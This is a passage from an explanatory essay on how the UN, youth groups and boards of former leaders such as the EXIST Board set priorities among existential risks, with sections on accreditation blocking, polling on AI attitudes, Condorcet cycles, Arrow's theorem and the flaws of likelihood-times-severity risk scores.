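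Folly and colleagues still want the UN to use a citizens' assembly regularly. One difficulty is that choosing members by lottery would give small countries much less weight than they have in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote. In an assembly of 100, each member would represent about 80 million people. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 inhabitants, could expect a seat about once in every 8,000 assemblies. Small island states therefore have reason to prefer the General Assembly, particularly on rising seas.

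A group of 100 is also too small to measure world opinion. If 30 per cent of humanity would put nuclear war first, an assembly could easily, by chance, contain anywhere from 21 to 39 people who would do so. An assembly's recommendations are worth having because its members have thought about them, so whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence. Members who read only about the most likely pandemic will probably rank pandemics lower than members who also read about the worst one.

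### How one government can keep a group out

Organisations that want to join a UN process often need accreditation, and in many forums a single government can block it. In 2026, individual governments blocked accreditation for many organisations at the UN's new Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies, a permanent forum where governments discuss cyberattacks and the rules states should follow online.

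Under the procedure described by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, relevant organisations that already have consultative status tell the secretariat that they want to take part. Others apply during a yearly window and are admitted if no government objects. Accreditation lasts for a five-year cycle. Accredited groups can attend the main sessions, speak in meetings set aside for outsiders, and speak after governments if there is time and the chair agrees, but only governments negotiate and make decisions.

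A government that objects must tell the chair but need not give a reason. The chair then holds informal talks for up to three months. After that, the chair can admit the organisation only by consensus, so one government can keep it out for as long as it likes, even if the other 192 want it in.

*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied. Russia alone objected to 43, including universities, think tanks and security companies, and objectors almost never gave a reason. Hakmeh and Kaspar disclose that their own organisations were among the 50. Their total of 92 is also open to question, because NAIIS (2026), a Russian association whose application succeeded, cites the secretariat for a figure of 70. If that figure is right and governments did block 50, they kept out an even larger share.

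Excluding stakeholders probably hurts poor countries most. A rich government can ask its own companies and universities about a new kind of attack, while a poorer one may depend on the experts who come to the meeting. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), supported by more than 30 organisations and individuals, makes this point and calls for governments to justify their objections.

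At the July session, some governments argued that the agreed rules allow objections and that objections help keep the discussions from becoming political, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). They are right about the rules, which every government accepted. Some vetting is also reasonable in a forum on state hacking, where an apparently independent institute could be working for an intelligence service. But without stated reasons, nobody can tell whether Russia had such suspicions about 43 organisations or just wanted fewer outsiders.

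Groups without accreditation can still send written comments, hold their own events and join the informal working groups, whose first meetings the UN scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. These options are useful, especially to technical experts, but less so to a group that wants to add a risk to the agenda, because governments negotiate the text in the main sessions.

Governments also control consultative status, so it is not a safe way around the problem. A committee of 19 states examines applications and can delay a decision by asking the applicant more questions. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Joint statement at NGO Committee consultation with ECOSOC accredited NGOs* objects to arbitrary and political blocking and asks for online access for people who can't get visas. If outsiders are valuable because they raise issues governments would rather leave out, governments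 are most likely to object to the most valuable ones.

### Do young people rank risks differently?

Young people might deserve a larger role even if they shared everyone else's priorities, but the case would be stronger if they saw dangers their elders missed. They mostly agree with their elders on the top risk. In the survey for AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries ranked 20 emerging risks. Climate change came first in every age group. AI and big data rose from seventh to second among the public as a whole.

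The larger gap was between the public and the 4,345 experts, who moved AI from fourth place in 2025 to first, Ipsos reports. Most of the experts in the previous year's edition, Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), worked for AXA. They may know a lot about insurable losses without knowing much about AI, and their ranking is weak evidence of how AI specialists would rank the risks.

The World Economic Forum also found broad agreement between age groups in its own network. Looking two years ahead, younger respondents worried more about misinformation than about geoeconomic confrontation, and the under-30s were especially concerned about the environment. Looking ten years ahead, the under-30s ranked biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards tenth, while people in their sixties ranked armed conflict between states tenth. These differences are small, and the Forum's network is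 not a representative sample of the world's young people.

Attitudes to AI have changed more. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned or more excited. The table, from Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), shows the percentage who were more concerned.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
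|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2021 the youngest adults were the least concerned about AI, but by 2026 only the oldest were more concerned than they were. Anyone who relied on the views of a 2021 youth panel on AI would have been badly wrong about the next group of 20-year-olds. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI that year.

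Much of this concern seems to be about work. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years, according to Pew Research Center (2026). YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found young adults more likely than older ones to fear for jobs they depend on, but also more likely to think everyone would share in the economic gains. Young adults were less worried about the pace of AI development. A third of younger adults thought it was about right, while 79 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Tech Newsday's report on the same poll, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*.

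Young people are more pessimistic about AI's long-run effects, though. In Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026), 48 per cent of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 and over. A negative effect could mean anything from unemployment to extinction, so this does not show that the young give existential risk a higher priority.

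Even people who expect extinction may not make it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some may have used "likely" loosely, and others may see nothing that a politician could do. Either way, the result is a reason to be less confident that wider participation will push existential risk up the list of priorities. An assembly could change people's minds, since its members would have time to consider what follows if extinction is likely, but nobody has yet tried this with a global assembly on AI.

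Organised youth groups are more focused on catastrophe than young people in general. Encode, an American group that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager, issued a call to world leaders in 2024 that covered false information, civil rights, jobs, autonomous weapons and international cooperation on AI safety. It later co-sponsored a California law, signed in September 2025, that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Encode's members seem to have spent much more time thinking about these dangers than the average 20-year-old, which makes them more useful as advocates but less representative of their generation.

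### Unelected, privileged and consulted for show

Critics ask what right such groups have to speak for anyone. Almost nobody elects youth delegates or charity directors, and some governments use this to argue that only states should decide. At the July event, the head of a Kenyan organisation told Guterres that civil society outnumbered the member states and asked where its "majority voice" was. There are more organisations than governments, but their number doesn't show how many people agree with them. Two groups with opposite aims can both claim to speak for young people, and an ambassador has no good way to choose between them.

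The best reply is that a group needs a mandate to make decisions, but not to point out a problem. If a student warns that a draft no longer covers engineered viruses, it makes no difference how many people voted for the student. This argument supports a right to speak, submit text and receive an answer, but not a vote. Advocates who want equal power with governments need a better argument. Unions at the International Labour Organization, for example, can argue that their members choose their leaders.

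The complaint about privilege is better supported. Folly and colleagues, who favour participation, acknowledge that jargon, language barriers, visa rules and lack of money can make the UN "accessible only to insiders". They also report that some governments object to the influence of organisations from richer countries. A young person who can afford an unpaid month in New York, speaks fluent English and holds a passport that gets a visa quickly is not typical of people under 30, most of whom live in Asia and Africa.

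Organisers can recruit people from less privileged backgrounds. The Commission's board draws members from poorer regions and fragile states, and is linked to local youth boards in more than 50 partner countries. Choosing members by lottery goes further, but only if organisers also pay them and supply interpreters and internet access. Otherwise many of the people drawn will have to refuse. These measures are expensive for an organisation that could not fund one envoy. Leaving the decisions to governments doesn't remove privilege either, since diplomats are rarely poor.

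The UN has consulted many people, but Folly and colleagues complain that it does so sporadically. They count 7 million responses to the survey that helped shape the Sustainable Development Goals, and more than a million to another for the UN's 75th anniversary, along with 3,500 organised discussions. With so many responses, officials can also find support for almost any policy they already prefer. People whose ideas they leave out seldom learn why, as happened with the popular proposal for a civil society champion at the UN.

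A simple safeguard would be to require governments to respond publicly to recommendations. They could still reject a recommendation, but they would have to explain why and give a date for reconsidering it. This would cost little and let outsiders tell whether a government had seriously considered the recommendation. Guterres came close to this idea in July when he said that engagement must be "structured, sustained, and linked to decision-making". But he announced only that the network of UN staff who deal with civil society would expand to every agency. Those staff can help a youth group find the right official, but they can't make a government reply.

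## The case for a small board of former leaders and young leaders

Supporters of a small board want to use former leaders' access to governments to reduce existential risk. A former prime minister can often telephone the current one, while a youth group may wait months for a government to reply. The proposed board would bring together former heads of government and young leaders, and would be small enough for them to discuss nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI in a single conversation.

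Former leaders know how cabinets and summits work, and most will not run for office again, so they can recommend measures that would lose votes now and might not bring benefits for 30 years. Young leaders are supposed to keep the group's attention on that longer period. In *Young Leaders Spearhead Discussions on Transforming Planetary Security* (2025), One Young World, which runs a yearly summit for young leaders, argues for combining the two groups. It argues that people who governed during the Cold War or the Troubles in Northern Ireland have experience that the young lack, while the young have more energy and urgency.

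Supporters also think a board could deal with existential threats as a whole. The European Leadership Network's *How to save the world* finds that no body does this now, although treaties and organisations exist for individual risks. This matters if the threats affect one another. For example, a war could destroy the laboratories that detect new diseases, and an agency responsible only for health can do little to prevent the war.

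The main weakness of such a board is that former leaders can no longer commit their countries' money or votes. They can only try to persuade their successors, some of whom are old opponents. The best test of the idea so far is the Existential Security Threats (EXIST) Board.

### From Belfast to Dublin

The board grew out of the InterAction Council, an association of former heads of state and government. On 5 October 2023, at One Young World's summit in Belfast, young leaders met Bertie Ahern, a former Irish prime minister and co-chair of the InterAction Council, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. One Young World's *Global Youth Security Council* puts the number of young leaders at eight, while Nurse (2023), in *Strategy X*, puts it at 11. The meeting led to the Global Youth Security Council, which had 14 members by January 2024. The organisers chose them from One Young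 World's network to cover a range of expertise.

Eleven of the 14 came from outside Europe and Northern America, a much better spread than in the UN's first risk survey. But not all of them began with a focus on extinction. In a statement at the House of Lords in London in January 2024, the Global Youth Security Council (2024) set out six objectives, including better health systems and "ethical technology", without naming nuclear weapons or AI. The statement's only worked example was community reforestation. Kolfinna Tómasdóttir, one of the council's co-chairs, co-founded a group on AI and existential risk at about the same time, so some members clearly had the worst dangers in mind.

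InterAction Council's *Advancing a Global Security Council on Existential Threats for Humanity* (2024) describes the organisers' plan at that meeting for an intergenerational "Global Security Council" that would design and deliver a strategy, with young leaders as co-chairs. The board first met in Beijing on 9 October 2024, under a more modest name. Its co-chairs were Ahern and Ella Robertson McKay, the managing director of One Young World, the organisation behind the youth council. She was not one of the youth council's 14 members herself.

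The founding members were the InterAction Council, One Young World with its youth council, Club de Madrid (another association of former leaders), Leaders for Peace, the Club of Rome, and the Global Futures Platform, an online library of digital tools. The Beijing meeting was part of the InterAction Council's yearly plenary. Few youth groups could have arranged what followed two days later, when the InterAction Council's members met President Xi Jinping and shared their recommendations (InterAction Council, *Launch of an intergenerational Global Existential Security Threats Board*, 2024).

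Access of this kind can make a group of former leaders look less impartial, though. In the InterAction Council's *Beijing Statement* (2024), the former leaders praised China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure investment abroad, as contributing to "a solid foundation for peace and security". They may well have believed it, but the statement would be awkward to present in Washington or Delhi. The Council has been blunter with other powers. In its *State of the World Address, 2025* (2025), it recalls that in 2023 it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine "in the strongest possible terms".

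The second meeting took place online on 6 February 2025 and lasted 90 minutes. InterAction Council's *List of Participants* (2025) lists 25 people. Only two were former heads of government, Ahern and Djoomart Otorbaev of Kyrgyzstan, and four were members of the youth council. Most of the others came from health bodies, academies and non-governmental organisations. The only serving diplomat was a second secretary from an Irish embassy, and nobody is listed as representing Club de Madrid or Leaders for Peace.

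In May 2025 Ahern and Robertson McKay led a session on the board's work at the InterAction Council's next plenary, in Dublin. The InterAction Council's *Young Leaders Act as a Catalyst to Transform Planetary Security* (2025) announced that One Young World had proposed an academy for young people working on existential threats, and that the World Academy of Art and Science, an international association of scholars, had backed a youth campaign called Y-EXIST. The association also launched another youth committee, which seems a lot of structure for a board that has met so few times.

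### Six functions

The board's purpose is to strengthen the ability of international bodies to prevent and reduce existential threats, "in order to ensure human survival". Its terms of reference, which fit on one slide, also list six functions and a commitment to ethical values. The table matches each function to the closest activity the organisers had reported by May 2025.

| Function | Closest reported activity |
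|---|---|
| Risks and priorities | A table of threats and an open discussion |
| Strategic responses | Strategy X-EXIST, a short summary "for discussion" |
| Sustainable systems | Outline plans for climate, pandemics and peace, and over 400 digital tools |
| Communication | A website, social media and a campaign video |
| Multilateral collaboration | The youth council's attendance at the UN's Summit of the Future |
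| Diplomacy | The InterAction Council's meeting with Xi |

The board had some activity to report under every heading, but most of it was preparation. The terms also don't specify the number of seats, the length of service or how members are admitted or removed, which a board would normally settle early.

The lack of a size limit weakens the argument that a small group can agree more easily. The organisers invited ten more kinds of member and partner, from regional representatives to donors, and a board with representatives of every group they invited would be closer to a conference. If all 25 people at the second meeting had spoken equally, with no presentations, each would have had less than four minutes.

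### Four threats rated "High"

Strategy X-EXIST sorts threats into four groups named after clusters of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. For the second meeting, Jo Nurse, the InterAction Council's director general for existential security threats, prepared slides that rate the danger in every group as "High". The table condenses the ratings in Nurse (2025), *Strengthening Global Governance to Prevent Threats & Reduce Risks to Human Existence*.

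| Group | Main threats | Rating | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Runaway climate change | High | The next few years are critical |
| People | Pandemics, natural or synthetic | High | Already emerging |
| Peace | Regional conflicts, nuclear disaster | High | While weapons and reactors remain poorly controlled |
| Prosperity | Emerging technology, unsustainable growth | High | Artificial general intelligence likely in 3–5 years |
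| Other | Volcanoes, asteroids | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Nurse doesn't explain whether "High" means likely, severe or both. The label "Uncertain" is odd too, because astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact better than anyone can estimate the chance of nuclear war.

Four equal ratings keep every member's main concern on the list. A climate campaigner and a disarmament campaigner can both support the strategy without either accepting that their cause comes second. But if a foundation offered the board $10 million to spend on one threat, the ratings would not help the board choose. The board could ask to split the money equally among the four groups, but that would make sense only if an extra $2.5 million did about as much good in each, which is unlikely.

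A defender could reply that ranking the threats separately is a mistake when each makes the others worse. Nurse's slides for the Dublin session, *Transforming Peace and Security for People and the Planet* (2025), give several examples. Rising seas could flood nuclear reactors, a warmer climate exposes people to more animal diseases, and wars take money away from climate policy. These are good reasons to discuss the threats together, but a board would still have to choose where to begin. The links between threats might even help it choose. If war makes all the other threats harder to manage, the board could reasonably start there.

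The strategy did become more selective within each group. InterAction Council's *Strategy X-EXIST* (2024), a draft from October 2024, gave quantum computing and genetic engineering as examples of emerging technology and did not prioritize any threat. By April 2025, InterAction Council's *Strategy X-EXIST* (2025) had replaced those examples with artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work). It also marked priorities in each group: runaway climate change, synthetic pandemics, conflicts that risk nuclear catastrophe, and ungoverned artificial general intelligence. This list is much more useful than the first, even though it doesn't rank the priorities.

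It is hard to tell who made these choices, because none of the board's published papers states a decision rule, such as a vote, a consensus or a points system. The draft agenda for the second meeting, InterAction Council's *Second Meeting of the Global Existential Security Threats Board* (2025), set aside half an hour for four speakers and an "open discussion on priority risks". It included no vote and no talk on AI, although participants raised the need to control emerging technologies. Nurse presented before the discussion, and her table of threats was the same in Dublin three months later.

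The four groups are older than the board. Nurse had presented an earlier version of the strategy at the Belfast meeting that led to the youth council. The members may have fully agreed with it, but they seem to have discussed a framework that an official had already written, much as respondents to the UN's survey rated a list that officials had already approved. The strategy is therefore weaker evidence of what former leaders and young leaders would choose together than its origins suggest.

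### A new UN agency

The youth council made the most ambitious request. In 2024 it wrote to the President of the UN General Assembly to ask for a specialised UN agency to prevent existential threats, with young leaders involved in running it. A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization, has its own founding treaty, members and budget. The President can't create one, so governments would have to negotiate the treaty and pay for the agency.

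There is no public record of a reply. Even a favourable one would probably have had no effect, because governments soon afterwards declined to fund a single envoy for future generations. The Millennium Project's *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021) had already made a more modest request, asking Guterres for an office to coordinate research on preventing human extinction, but the UN has not set one up.

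Some of the former leaders' other requests were more practical. In Beijing they called on countries to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to stop keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes. China, their host, has had a "no first use" policy since 1964, so the first request was in effect for other countries. InterAction Council's *The Dublin PACT for Peace* (2025) called for stronger control of weapons and AI, but it addressed "leaders" in general and set no deadlines. No government appears to have changed a policy in response to either statement.

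In both February and May 2025, Nurse's slides listed the board's relationship with member states and the UN, and its secretariat and resources, as still "to be strengthened". Without a secretariat, nobody has the job of following up a letter. The weak relationship with governments is more worrying, because former leaders are on the board mainly for their access to governments.

### No record of activity in 2026

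No public record shows the board meeting or issuing a statement in 2026. InterAction Council's *40th Annual Plenary Meeting* announced a gathering in Hong Kong from 18 to 20 May 2026 but did not mention the board. In late October, the latest board event on the InterAction Council's home page was the online meeting of February 2025. The board may have met privately in Hong Kong, and nobody has announced its closure, but a board that exists partly to communicate would normally publicize its meetings.

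The board's partners have continued their work without mentioning it. In May 2026 the World Academy of Art and Science devoted an issue of its newsletter on existential risk, *EXTRA Newsletter* (2026), to young people, the board's own subject. The issue lists youth events in four countries but does not mention the board, although an editor attended the board's second meeting. Club de Madrid brought together 26 former heads of state and government that summer to discuss global public goods, according to its *Annual Policy Dialogue 2026* (2026).

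Former leaders are still willing to speak together. Rockefeller Foundation's *Around 100 Former Heads of State and Government Call on Current Leaders* (2026) reports that in September about 100 of them called on their successors to renew international cooperation. The EXIST Board probably struggled to turn occasional meetings into continuous work, which takes staff and money.

### The Elders' open letter

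The Elders, a group of former leaders and campaigners that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, tried a simpler approach. On 15 February 2024, they and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter to world leaders. *Former world leaders call for long view leadership on threats to humanity* (Duncan, 2024) reports more than 130 prominent signatories at the launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* now lists 2,672 signatures. Santos, who had helped start the youth council four months earlier, was among the Elders behind the letter.

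The letter covers the climate and nature crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. The InterAction Council chose four similar priorities in April 2025, but from a longer list of threats that included migration and crowded cities. The letter also proposes a policy for each threat. Look to the Stars reports that the signatories wanted governments to pay for the move away from fossil fuels, conclude a fair pandemic treaty, restart nuclear arms talks and build global governance for AI.

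Naming specific policies lets people check whether governments adopt them. In May 2025, for example, governments adopted a pandemic agreement, which met one of the letter's requests in some form. The signatories can't claim much of the credit, because governments had started negotiating the agreement more than two years before the letter. It would be much harder to check whether governments had promoted "planetary peace", one of the aims in Strategy X-EXIST.

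The Elders avoided ranking the four threats too. A board could overcome two limits of a letter, which are that thousands of people can sign it without discussing which request matters most, and that they have no further role once they have signed. The Elders themselves have continued the work, though. They published principles on AI for leaders in September 2026, and in their *Open letter to G20 leaders* (2026) they asked the governments of the largest economies to do more about a single threat, an Ebola outbreak in Africa.

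### Influence without a mandate

Critics object that such groups have no mandate. Voters once elected Ahern and Santos, but not to set priorities for humanity, and the organisers picked the youth council. As with youth groups, this matters little while a board only advises, but would matter a good deal if a board became responsible for delivering a global strategy, as the organisers proposed at the House of Lords.

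Supporters reply that informal groups have influenced governments before. The InterAction Council's account of its own past gives this claim little support. The council recalls that its leaders worked hard to bring Russia into closer cooperation with other countries after the Cold War, and that in 2010 it issued a declaration on reducing nuclear weapons, but neither example shows that any government acted differently as a result.

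In January 2007 four retired American politicians and officials, George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn, published a newspaper article that called for a world without nuclear weapons and listed steps towards it. President Barack Obama adopted the goal in a speech in Prague in April 2009. After meeting the four men the following month, he said they had helped to inspire his policy. A year after the speech, the United States and Russia signed a treaty that limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

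The four men can't take all the credit, since Obama already favoured disarmament and an older treaty was about to expire. One of their main requests was for the Senate to approve the treaty banning nuclear tests, and it still hasn't. But a president said publicly that they had influenced him, and the EXIST Board has no evidence of influence that strong.

They had several advantages over the board. They concentrated on one threat, listed specific steps, and mainly addressed a government they knew from the inside. Their well-known records on defence also made it harder for opponents to dismiss disarmament as naive. These advantages depended little on having young members or covering every existential threat, so the example supports using former leaders more than it supports the board's particular design.

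The board could still try something similar. The four men proposed, among other things, giving leaders more warning time before deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, which is close to the Beijing request about missiles on high alert. A few former leaders could take that request to one nuclear-armed government and keep returning until they got an answer. The board would have to put nuclear weapons ahead of its other three priorities for a while, and its members have not yet shown that they could agree to that.

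## Can different rankings be combined into one list?

If the members of a board each put a different threat first, they could keep arguing until they agreed, or they could use a rule to combine their rankings into one list. A rule is quicker, and nobody has to give in. But sensible rules can produce different lists from the same rankings, and sometimes a rule produces no list at all.

Suppose governments, civil society and youth groups have one vote each and rank three risks as follows.

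| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | War | Climate | AI |
| Civil society | Climate | AI | War |
| Youth groups | AI | War | Climate |

The obvious rule is to compare the risks two at a time and let the majority decide each pair. Governments and youth groups rank war above climate, so war beats climate by two votes to one. Governments and civil society rank climate above AI, but civil society and youth groups rank AI above war. So whichever risk goes first, two of the three groups rank another one above it.

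This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785. Each group's own ranking is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the rankings are combined.

A chair can hide the cycle by holding only two votes, the second between the winner of the first and the remaining risk. If the first vote is war against climate, war wins and then loses to AI. If it is climate against AI, climate wins and then loses to war. If it is AI against war, AI wins and then loses to climate. The risk left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the priority.

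A points ranking can't produce a cycle, but here it leaves all three risks tied. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, each risk gets six points.

Cycles are probably uncommon. If three groups ranked three risks at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 per cent, would produce one. The chance rises with the number of risks. But real groups don't rank at random, and if most of them share a favourite, it will win every pairwise vote. Cycles are more likely in the middle of a long list, or when each group has formed around its own cause.

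### Weighting the groups

Unequal weights would break the tie, but setting them by headcount, which seems natural, could let one group decide the whole list. If the 83 government representatives and 387 people from civil society in the UN's first survey had voted as in the table, along with 100 youth respondents counted separately, civil society would have had 387 of the 570 votes and its ranking would have won every pairwise contest. The combined list would still have been climate, AI, war even if governments and youth groups had reversed their own rankings.

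A group without a majority has less control than its size suggests. If governments have 40 per cent of the votes, civil society 35 and youth groups 25, any two groups can still outvote the third, so the cycle returns. The points ranking now produces a winner, climate, with an average of 2.10 points to war's 2.05. Governments are the largest group but don't get their first choice, war, because they rank climate second and civil society ranks it first.

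It is also unclear whom to count. Counting respondents favours civil society. Counting the people each group claims to represent favours governments, which could claim nearly all of humanity. Youth groups might reply that about half of humanity is under 30, but this would help them only if others accepted that they represent everyone that age. Each choice favours a different group, and the groups will probably realise this before they agree on one.

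Giving each group an equal vote isn't neutral either. Counting youth groups separately from civil society gives the non-governmental side two votes instead of one. Businesses and scientists could reasonably ask for their own votes too.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule might avoid these problems. He didn't test rules one at a time. He wrote down what a good rule should do and asked whether any rule could do it all. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), and put in terms of risks, he had five conditions:

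- The rule works whatever rankings the groups submit.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every group puts one risk above another, the combined list does too.
- There is no single group whose preferences the combined list must always follow.
- The order of any two risks in the combined list depends only on how the groups rank those two, and not on where they put a third.

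Arrow proved that with three or more risks, no rule based on rankings meets all five conditions. Majority voting breaks the condition against cycles, and copying the governments' list breaks the one against a dictator. A points ranking breaks the last condition, which is the most disputed.

For example, suppose each group ranks four risks, giving four points to its first choice and one to its last. Governments rank war first, then climate, AI and pandemics. Civil society and youth groups both rank climate first, then war, AI and pandemics. Climate wins by 11 points to 10. If governments then move climate to the bottom of their list, climate falls to 9 points and war wins, even though no group has changed which of the two it ranks higher.

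Governments could do this on purpose. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the points ranking in the 18th century, reportedly answered this objection by saying that he had meant his scheme for honest people. Anonymous survey respondents may be honest enough, since none of them can expect to change the result, but diplomats instructed to secure a particular result may not be. The UN's top-five question is open to the same tactic, because a respondent who wants war to rank first can leave climate out of the five.

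The theorem shows that no rule based on rankings is guaranteed to meet all the conditions every time, so a body has to decide which condition it can best do without. It doesn't show that groups can never agree, or that every attempt to combine their rankings will go wrong.

A method for combining rankings often doesn't need to handle every possible set of rankings. If the question is how much to spend on preventing pandemics, most people have a preferred amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when voters' preferences follow this pattern and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's preferred option wins. This helps with setting budgets and deciding how strict laboratory rules should be. It helps less with ranking war, climate and AI, which have no obvious order. Discussion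 might create one, for example if the groups agreed that the nearest danger should come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern, which is a reason to let groups talk before they rank.

Another option is to be less strict about what counts as a ranking, for instance by letting a body treat war as level with climate, and climate as level with AI, while still putting war above AI. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found that this gives each member of some set a veto, so they can put one risk above another only if they all agree. Consensus at the UN works in close to the same way. In the example, if all three groups have a veto, the result is a three-way tie, much like the EXIST Board's four ratings of "High".

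### Ratings and probabilities instead of rankings

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A ranking shows that youth groups put AI above war, but not whether they consider war a close second or hardly worth mentioning. Each group could provide some of this missing information by also grading the risks as urgent, serious, moderate or minor.

| | War | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
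| Governments | Urgent | Moderate | Minor |
| Civil society | Minor | Urgent | Moderate |
| Youth groups | Serious | Minor | Urgent |
| Middle grade | Serious | Moderate | Moderate |

The rankings are the same as before, but war comes first if the groups order the risks by each one's middle grade. With an odd number of groups, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades.

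Grading depends on the groups using the words in the same way, though. If governments call a risk "serious" when youth groups would call it "urgent", the middle grade means very little. When people may have very different thresholds for each grade, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and something much like Arrow's problem returns. The economist Amartya Sen similarly found that measuring how strongly each person prefers things isn't enough if nobody can compare those measurements between people. The UN and the World Economic Forum both average ratings from 1 to 7, which makes sense only if one respondent's 5 is roughly as bad as another's.

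Expert estimates of probability are easier to compare, because 10 per cent means the same to a diplomat as to a student, although the formulas for pooling them disagree. But probabilities don't measure how much an outcome matters, and turning factual judgements into a decision can also produce a paradox. Three experts might agree that a risk deserves priority only if it is both likely and preventable. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is likely but can't be prevented, and one thinks it is preventable but unlikely. Two of the three consider it likely and two consider it preventable, but only one would give it priority. The panel would therefore prioritise the risk if it voted on each criterion separately, but not if it voted directly on priority, so it should choose the voting method before it knows the result.

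### Who draws up the list

All these rules need a fixed list of risks, but officials have to decide whether climate change is one risk or several, and their decision can change which risk ranks first.

Suppose 100 people each name the risk that worries them most. Forty say damage to the environment, 35 say war and 25 say AI, so the environment comes first. If the organisers had listed extreme weather, loss of species and pollution separately, the 40 votes might have split 16, 13 and 11. War would then have come first and AI second, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

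In a top-five ranking, splitting a risk into several entries can give it more weight in the results. If first place earns five points and fifth place earns one, each respondent gives out 15 points. A respondent who cares mainly about the environment can give at most 5 points to a single environmental entry, but can give 12 to three entries, leaving 3 for everything else. Together, the environmental entries take more places near the top of the final list, even if none scores higher than the single entry did. War loses points because people who used to rank it second now rank it lower.

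Something like this may affect the World Economic Forum's results. Its 2026 list has several environmental entries, including extreme weather, biodiversity loss, pollution and shortages of natural resources. When respondents picked one risk for 2026, extreme weather was the only environmental entry in the top ten. When they rated every risk over ten years, five of the top ten were environmental. The longer period surely explains part of this, so the comparison isn't a clean test. But the Forum reports that 23 of the 33 risks got 2 per cent of the picks or less in the single-choice count, and with shares that small, splitting or merging an entry could change its rank a lot.

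A risk can also rank lower when its consequences are listed as separate risks. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked low over two years because respondents saw it either as distant or as part of other risks on the list, such as armed conflict and misinformation. Someone who fears that AI will make wars more likely has to decide whether to record that fear under AI or under war.

The UN's list has one entry for AI and other frontier technologies, while the 2026 expert study by Saeri and colleagues divides AI into 24 risks. If the UN had replaced that entry with those 24, nearly half of its list would be about AI. Both approaches are valid because insurers need narrow categories and a summit needs broad ones. But the number of AI risks in the top ten would mean something very different in each list.

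Organisers could reduce the problem by reporting how many people put at least one environmental risk in their top five, a figure that changes much less when an entry is divided. They could also give half the respondents a list with the entries merged and see whether the order changed, which would cost almost nothing in an online survey.

### Extreme risks on a scale of 1 to 7

Rating scales introduce a different kind of error, which ranks existential risks in particular too low. Compare a war with a 50 per cent chance of killing a million people and an engineered virus with a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion.

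| | War | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 500,000 | 80 million |
| Plausible likelihood rating | 4 | 1 |
| Plausible severity rating | 5 | 7 |
| Likelihood × severity | 20 | 7 |

The virus has 160 times as many expected deaths as the war, but the war's score is almost three times as high. Both sets of ratings follow the UN's scale. The war's likelihood rating of 4 means "neither likely nor unlikely", which fits a 50 per cent chance, and the virus already has the highest severity rating. But the scale shrinks the difference in severity much more than the difference in likelihood. The war is 50 times as likely as the virus and gets a likelihood rating four times as high, while the virus would kill 8,000 times as many people and gets a severity rating only 1.4 times as high.

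Risk analysts have criticised such scores for years. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses grids that sort risks by rated likelihood and severity, and credits the analyst Anthony Cox with showing that they can do worse than choosing at random. This is most likely to happen when the worst outcomes are also the least probable, as with most causes of extinction.

One fix is to make each step on a scale stand for the same multiple and then add the ratings instead of multiplying them, which amounts to adding logarithms. The war then scores 5.7, the sum of −0.3 (the logarithm of 0.5) and 6 (the logarithm of a million). The virus scores 7.9, the sum of −2 and 9.9. The virus now ranks higher, and the gap of 2.2 corresponds to the true ratio of about 160. Britain's risk register already spaces its likelihood scores by a constant multiple.

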